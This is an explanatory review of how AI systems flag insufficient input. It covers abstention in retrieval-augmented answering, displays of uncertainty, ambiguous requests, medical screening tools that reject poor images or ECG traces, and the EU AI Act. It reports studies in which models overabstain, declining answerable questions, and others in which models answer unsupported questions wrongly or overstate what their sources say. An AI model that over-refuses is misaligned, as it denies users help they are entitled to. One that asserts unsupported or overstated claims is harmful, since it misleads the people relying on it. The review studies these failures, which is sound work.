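| Model | No answer, insufficient passages | Right, insufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Wrong among answers given, insufficient passages | Wrong among answers given, sufficient passages |
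|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 81% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 40% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 79% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 71% | 18% |
| Gemma 27B | 55.8% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 78% | 26% |

The models answered between 27% and 50% of the questions that the passages lacked the information to answer, and most of those answers were wrong for every model except GPT-4o. A reliable mark for insufficient passages would have been very useful to users here. It would be less useful on the larger public question sets in the same paper, where the stronger models gave right answers to 35–62% of questions with insufficient passages because they could often answer from what they had learned in training. A warning would frequently have appeared beside a right answer.

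Tests of newer models have had conflicting results. Chen and colleagues told 12 openly available models to reply "unanswerable" if the passages provided lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some also refused many questions with sufficient passages. Qwen3-14B, one of the more cautious models, refused 27% of such questions.

A similar instruction worked much better in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small study of three-part questions. For example, a student might ask an admissions assistant about a degree, an English test and a grade average when the assistant's material covers only the first two. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to use only the material and to say where it fell short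 reduced these figures to 0% and 6%.

Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as several of the models that did badly in Chen and colleagues' test, so size alone can't explain the difference. The gaps were probably easier to find in Mohammadi's test, because the material didn't address a whole part of the question, while Chen and colleagues used passages that nearly answered it. Mohammadi's test had only 30 cases, all written by one person.

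Models can also abstain too much. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, reports that Qwen3.6 declined to answer 75% of questions when given five retrieved abstracts, but only 23% when given none. For Qwen3.8, the figures were 50% and 4%. When the abstracts lacked the answer, the models treated the question as unanswerable, even in some cases where they could answer it without the abstracts.

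*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Small models that could follow an instruction to abstain when the passage lacked the answer failed to abstain when the passage gave a wrong one. A check for sufficient context could also fail, because the altered passage still contains an answer.

The model's behaviour depends partly on instructions that the developer wrote and the user never sees, so the user can't assume that the documents support the model's answer.

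### Uncertainty shown on the answer

Some designers instead show how uncertain the model is about what it wrote. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of doing this. They asked 192 people in the United States who did not work in medicine to answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. The model had written its answers in advance, and half were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web before deciding.

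One group of 48 saw no uncertainty. The other three groups, also of 48, each saw one of these displays:

- **Whole answer:** a bar showed one uncertainty figure, which the model had supplied when asked.
- **Relations:** a diagram linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure.
- **Tokens:** red shading marked uncertain words. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. If the model gave a word probability p as it wrote, the word's uncertainty was 1 − p.

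| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 points | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 points | 61.7% |
| Relations | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 points | 64.6% |
| Tokens | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 points | 64.8% |

The shaded words significantly raised overall agreement, from 67.4% to 73.0%, but people agreed more with both right and wrong answers. The gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones barely changed, and accuracy did not improve. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking individual words reassured people. The gap was smaller with the whole-answer bar, but not statistically significantly so.

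The diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened a link on 31.8% of questions, versus 55.7% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 24.7%, versus 34.2%. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. The drop in searches seems to have come mostly on right answers, because the diagram group still searched on 33.9% of the wrong ones. Searching less on right answers would be a sensible way to save effort, but the group's decisions were no more accurate.

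All three displays show uncertainty about the output but don't show whether the input was adequate. The researchers did not vary whether the questions were complete or whether supporting documents were missing. A common phrase can have a high probability even if no document supports it, and a word may be red only because several synonyms would have fitted. If a user forgot to mention a patient's age, none of the displays would show that it was missing.

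### Marks for missing documents and unsupported claims

A display of the input's adequacy could start with a check that runs before the model answers. RINSE, a program by Chen and colleagues, checks whether the passages given to the model cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages, taken together, as sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a much larger model that was asked directly.

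RINSE adds its three results into one number, so the user can't see what is missing. A message such as "The documents name the director but don't give a birth date" would be more useful, because the user could look for the missing fact. On its weakest set of questions, RINSE ranked only 68.4% of pairs correctly, so these messages would sometimes be wrong. Chen and colleagues did not test how users would respond to such messages.

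Joren and colleagues used their sufficiency check to decide when a model should refuse to answer. For some models, combining the check with the model's confidence in its answer raised accuracy by 2–10% on the questions the model answered. This test did not involve users either.

When passages narrow down an answer without settling it, *CLADE* (2026) proposes answering at the level of a category instead of refusing. If a document shows that a bird is a gull but not which species, "a gull" is more useful than a refusal and safer than a guess. Similarly, an assistant could answer the parts of a question that the documents cover and mark the others "not in your documents", as in Mohammadi's instruction. Neither study tested whether users notice or understand the limits of such answers.

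The software can also check the finished answer and mark claims that the documents don't support. An existing measure called RAGAS faithfulness calculates

supported statements / all statements

An answer with three supported statements and one saying "I don't have that information" scores 0.75, although the last statement is what the user needs to know. Mohammadi tried the measure on 20 hand-checked answers, and all of them scored below the maximum, including five that he had judged free of unsupported claims.

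Smaller distortions are harder to mark. When told to stay within the material, the models rarely invented facts, but they sometimes overstated its certainty, for example by changing "Most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers, it found added or strengthened claims in 2% of the covered parts for its own answers and 8% for Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the same answers and found them in 17% and 19%. A sentence could therefore go unmarked only because the checker was lenient.

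### Passages beside the answer

Users who read the source passages can judge for themselves how well those passages support the AI's answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess eight claims with an AI fact-checker. The screen showed the AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

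In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10–28% clicked links to outside sources. Opening a box takes less effort than leaving the page, but the tasks also differed, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

People relied on 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly affect these rates, but it did affect reading. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with one. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the documents less, and some doctors seem to have treated DITTO's gallery of patients the same way.

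The documents probably helped people reject wrong verdicts, but every group could open them, so the study can't measure how much. The study varied whether the AI was right, not whether the documents were sufficient. Participants could say they needed more information, the right response to an insufficient passage, but the study did not test whether they said so at the right times. The display also hid where the documents came from, and some people took statistics as a sign of reliability, although a passage with many statistics can still lack the one the verdict depends on.

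### Requests that could mean several things

Sometimes the user's request itself lacks information the model needs to answer it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. A model may even identify the missing information while reasoning and then answer anyway.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies requests that fit more than one object. In its puzzle task, a person who can see the finished pattern tells an AI which of 24 pieces to place. The request "the pink piece" is inadequate if the AI has two pink pieces, but the person can't see the AI's pieces and has no reason to suspect a problem.

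The researchers asked the models for a probability p_i that each piece was the intended one, then measured how widely the model spread these probabilities:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

H is 0 if the model is certain, 0.69 if two pieces are equally likely, and 3.18 if all 24 are. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, H rose from 1.29 to 2.77 and the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Adding similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed H. The models often moved their probability to one of the similar pieces instead of dividing it between them. A warning based on H could therefore flag a vague request but miss a confusing set of pieces.

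The models seldom asked for clarification. With pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

Poelitz and colleagues then showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and asked whether they would accept each move. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
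| The AI's usual message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 point |
| A precise description of the chosen piece added | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 points |
| Description, with doubt expressed on some wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 points |
| Description, with doubt expressed when H was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 points |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 points |

The usual message often just repeated the person's own words, so it didn't help them spot a misunderstanding. The expressions of doubt worked best when the researchers, who knew the right answers, placed them only on wrong moves, which a real system can't do. When H decided where they went, 69% of the marked moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves in the study. These marks made people reject more right moves, and the difference fell below what the description achieved alone, though not by a statistically significant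 amount.

The description needs no detector. If an assistant has two versions of a report and the user asks for a summary of "the March report", the assistant could begin with "Summary of the draft dated 3 March". The user can then notice if the assistant chose the wrong file, even if the model's uncertainty was low. Participants in the puzzle study judged recordings, so it is still untested whether people would read such a line and correct the mistake during their own work.

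## Systems in use and the rules that govern them

Nurses and patients often use AI systems in conditions that experiments leave out, such as bad light, slow internet and a queue of people. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy was one of the first that researchers observed in such conditions. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't find it early. The system examines photographs of the retina and gives no result when a photograph's quality is too poor.

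### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying the system. They visited regularly over eight months, according to Beede (2020) in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking pictures to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks. The specialist usually replied within one or two weeks. Beede and colleagues found that most nurses were comfortable looking for signs of the disease but couldn't judge how severe it was. The AI system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

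MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that Google's eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images it received. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold, but nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Many of the rejections may have been correct, because blur or a dark area can hide the parts of the eye the system needs to assess.

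Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and slow connections made every upload take longer. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours. Nurses were especially frustrated when they believed a rejected picture showed a healthy eye. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral might require time, money and travel.

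The system can therefore fail the user even when it is right to reject an image. It could be right that a photograph was too dark to read, but the nurse couldn't always brighten the picture and still had to decide what to tell the patient. Patients were automatically sent to another clinic. If the prospect of that trip keeps people away from screening, rejecting unclear photographs to prevent wrong diagnoses can leave some of them undiagnosed.

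The research team later changed that next step so that an eye specialist reviewed each ungradable picture alongside the patient's medical records, and the patient travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel and anxiety, but gives no figures.

### Later reports on the programme

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the system at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists also read every image as a precaution. Among 7,651 patients, the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and raised about as many false alarms as they did.

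The system had good accuracy, but the study doesn't establish whether its rejections helped. It referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but this total combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable pictures, so readers can't tell from it how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that software might judge whether a picture is gradable more objectively than a hurried person would, but they call this and other benefits "implied but unproven". They also note that a referral is little use where there is no specialist to see the patient.

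The problem also occurred in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, a study of the same system, reports that 596 of 4,537 patients (13%) had no gradable photographs. Google and its partners aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. At that rate, about 780,000 of them would produce no usable photograph, so what happens after a rejection matters a great deal.

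### Refusing an answer or warning about it

Among other retinal systems, IDx-DR gives no result when image quality is poor, while RetCAD advises the user to exclude the eye but still shows a score. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports how both performed on the same 1,716 patients.

| | IDx-DR | RetCAD |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without the pictures the system requires | 133 | 98 |
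| Patients whose pictures the system judged inadequate | 438, no result | 120, with a warning and a score |
| Patients with a result, including those with a warning | 1,145 (66.7%) | 1,618 (94.3%) |

RetCAD leaves more for the user to judge. A specialist might be able to tell from the picture whether the score was plausible, but a nurse who trusted the score could wrongly reassure a patient. These counts show how many people got a result, but not whether the additional results were right.

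The two systems also disagree about which pictures are adequate. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, researchers excluded 84 patients because IDx-DR judged their pictures too poor, then another 21 whose pictures IDx-DR had accepted but RetCAD judged too poor. A message that a photo is "inadequate" can therefore mislead, because another system or a doctor might be able to read it. The message "This system can't read this photo" would be more accurate.

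The Thai nurses suspected that many rejected pictures came from healthy eyes. This is plausible, but it would not justify ignoring rejections. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first pictures were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% had ungradable pictures again. About one in seven of those with gradable pictures the second time had retinopathy, although some may have developed it between screenings.

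According to *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, photographs of the eye can fail because the patient has small pupils or clouding inside the eye, which both become more common with age and with years of diabetes. Telling a nurse to hold the camera still would not help these patients.

### Advice on skin photographs

The review *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology* found that, in several studies, about 10% to 40% of the photographs patients submitted were of low quality. Patients who photograph their own skin can often fix such problems if they learn about them in time.

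Feedback on image quality works poorly when it comes after the user has submitted the image. In *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma*, people treated for melanoma sent photographs of worrying marks to a specialist nurse. Of 188 initial submissions, the nurse described 118 as blurred and only 45 as properly focused. She could make a decision from 79 of the 188 and asked for new pictures in nearly all the other cases. Patients sent new pictures in 48 cases and did not in 61. The photographs eventually resolved 90 concerns, 62 from the first pictures and 28 after more arrived.

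More than half of the requests went unanswered, even though these patients had already had cancer and so had strong reasons to reply. A patient who has put the phone away must find the mark again and may also need to find someone to hold the camera. An app that checked the picture immediately would avoid this delay.

ImageQX is a small program that judges whether a skin photograph is good enough for a dermatologist and, if it isn't, gives the reason, such as poor focus. *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography* estimates that the program would have stopped 1,819 unusable pictures from reaching dermatologists during its developers' data collection. The developers had not yet tested it with patients, so the estimate doesn't show how many people would have sent a better picture and how many would have given up.

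Training patients to take better photographs may help dermatologists diagnose them remotely. Saade and colleagues, in *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, collected three sets of pictures from each of 360 patients. A dermatologist using only the photographs patients took unaided matched the clinic's diagnosis 79% of the time. This rose to 84% with pictures patients took after brief training, and to 87% with pictures taken by a junior doctor. Agreement on treatment rose from 38% to 44% and 45%, respectively. Most of the disagreement about treatment remained even with good photographs, perhaps because a photograph can't supply everything a doctor learns in person.

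### Live meters for ultrasound

Ultrasound software can help users correct a poor view before they record an image. To film the heart, an operator holds a probe against the chest, and a small tilt can ruin the view. Caption Guidance, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2020, gives the operator instructions for moving the probe, displays a live meter of image quality, and records automatically when the quality is high enough.

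In the main trial described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients after a short course. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the size and function of the left side of the heart and for finding fluid around the heart. They judged 92.5% adequate for assessing the size of the right side. The trial measured whether experts could use the scans, not whether patients got better diagnoses or treatment.

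In a similar trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, novices scanned 240 patients with a program called HeartFocus. Of the clips the program recorded automatically, 99.7% were of diagnostic quality, compared with 93.9% of those it saved as the best available and 40.5% of those novices recorded manually.

The program records automatically only when it already rates the view as good. Novices probably recorded manually when the program would not, which would happen most often with the hardest patients. The large advantage for automatic recording in these figures therefore shows that the program recognises good views, but not how much its guidance improved them.

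Randomised trials give better evidence of that, because they assign the guidance at random. The review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that recent trials found gains in speed, image quality or both when novices had live guidance. Most of the studies it covers measure image quality by expert judgement. The guidance also combines a meter with instructions. A meter alone might help less, because a novice who sees only a quality score of 40 out of 100 still has to guess which way to tilt the probe.

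### Heart traces without a reading

Phone and watch apps record a simple electrocardiogram between two points on the body and check it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. They often give no result. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* combined studies of several watches and found that 15% of traces were inconclusive overall, and 20% for the Apple Watch.

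Some heart-rhythm apps distinguish traces with too much interference from clean traces whose rhythm the software can't classify. *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021), a joint statement by heart-rhythm societies, describes apps that label a trace "Unreadable" when movement or poor skin contact causes too much interference. A user who sees this label can sit still and try again, but repeating a clean recording that the software couldn't classify will probably produce the same trace.

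*Performance of a Mobile Single-Lead Electrocardiogram Technology for Atrial Fibrillation Screening* reports a test of KardiaMobile, a device of this kind, on 1,500 people in Ethiopia. The app gave a reading for 78% of people after one trace and 87% after a second, so retaking the trace recovered about two-fifths of the missing readings. As the staff gained experience, unreadable traces became much less common, but fast heartbeats and traces the app couldn't classify continued to appear. A cardiologist could judge the rhythm from a single trace for 97% of people.

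Of the evidence from these products, this most clearly supports the idea that feedback helps most when the user can fix the input on the spot. Practice reduced the faults that operators could control, but not those caused by the patient or the software's limits. The cardiologist's success also shows that most of the traces for which the software withheld a reading contained enough information to interpret. A second attempt was a reasonable first step, but many of the remaining cases were better handled by a person who could read the trace.

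*Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* looked at why four devices withheld readings, using 206 traces from each. A trace could have more than one problem, so the reasons overlap.

| | AliveCor | Apple | Fitbit | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive traces | 36 | 28 | 33 | 36 |
| With interference | 15 | 17 | 8 | 17 |
| With a fast heartbeat | 3 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
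| With slow conduction in the heart's main chambers | 11 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| With a pacemaker rhythm | 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Interference affected between 24% and 61% of the inconclusive traces, depending on the device. Telling all users to try again would therefore suit many of Apple's inconclusive traces but few of Fitbit's. Someone with a pacemaker could repeat the recording many times without getting a reading.

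The same study then applied a different algorithm to the same traces, and only one to five per device remained inconclusive. Most of the traces that had been inconclusive were therefore inadequate only for the original software. But software can always produce fewer inconclusive results by giving readings that are unreliable, so the change is an improvement only if the added readings are accurate.

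Whether a user gets a reading also depends on the limits the manufacturer chooses. The Apple Watch gives no reading above 150 beats per minute, the Samsung watch none above 120, and the Withings watch none above 100. A person whose heart beats 110 times a minute could get a reading from the Apple and Samsung watches but not from the Withings. The app could explain this with a line such as "Your heart rate is 110. This watch can read rates from 50 to 100." The user would then know that cleaning the sensor won't help, but that resting might if exercise had raised their heart rate.

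Published accuracy often leaves out the withheld readings. Apple reported that its watch detected 98.3% of atrial fibrillation and correctly cleared 99.6% of people without it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Single-Lead Electrocardiograms* notes that these figures exclude traces the watch couldn't classify, and that counting them would lower the figures to 90.5% and 85.2%. If the second pair treats every withheld reading as an error, the watch gave no answer for about 8% of people with atrial fibrillation and 14% of those without it:

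1 − 90.5 / 98.3 ≈ 0.08 and 1 − 85.2 / 99.6 ≈ 0.14

A withheld reading is less harmful than a wrong one, so the lower figures are arguably too harsh. But a buyer who sees only the higher figures may not expect readings to be withheld so often.

### When the case itself is unfamiliar

None of these studies compared repairable and unfamiliar inputs under the same display. The evidence for the pattern comes from different devices and patients, and most of it concerns data quality, not the decisions that followed. Whether an input is repairable also depends on the place and the time available, as well as on the fault. The Thai nurses could retake a dark photograph, but in a badly lit room the second picture might be no better.

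These products also check mainly for known faults, such as blur, interference or a heart rate outside a set range. A detector of unfamiliar cases would raise many false alarms, and even when an alarm was correct, the user would need a specialist rather than another photograph.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules on the inputs to high-risk systems, which include AI used in loan decisions and in many medical devices. It places separate duties on the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally.

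Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. Where appropriate, these must include specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the data used to train and test the system. They must also describe known circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy. The instructions for a retinal system, for example, could state which cameras it supports, how many pictures it needs and how dim the room should be.

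Article 26(4) requires deployers, to the extent that they control the input data, to ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. A clinic could meet part of this duty by using a supported camera and photographing the correct eye. It can't control clouding inside a patient's eye, so the duty is roughly limited to input problems that users can fix.

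The article's wording fits some data faults better than others. A single photograph can be relevant, but representativeness is normally a property of a collection, such as all the patients a clinic screens. A clinic whose patients are much older than those in the training data might have a problem under this article even if every photograph were sharp. The article has no guidance on how a nurse should judge an individual patient.

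Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 prescribes a display. Article 13 would allow a provider to put the input specifications in a manual that the nurse never opens, and some clinicians ignored even a gallery of similar patients that was one click away. Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer because it requires suitable interface tools that let people oversee the system effectively, understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A provider could use a quality warning or a distance score to help meet that duty, but the article names neither and sets no test of whether users respond to them correctly.

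These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law delays the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The other main changes in Orrick's overview are new bans, wider permission to process personal data to detect bias, and more enforcement power for the EU's AI Office.

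A patient who photographs a mole at home isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 26(4) therefore places no duty on the patient, and the instructions required by Article 13 are for deployers. Patients are the most likely to send a blurred picture and the least able to judge what decision it can support, so they depend on what the app's designer chose to show them.
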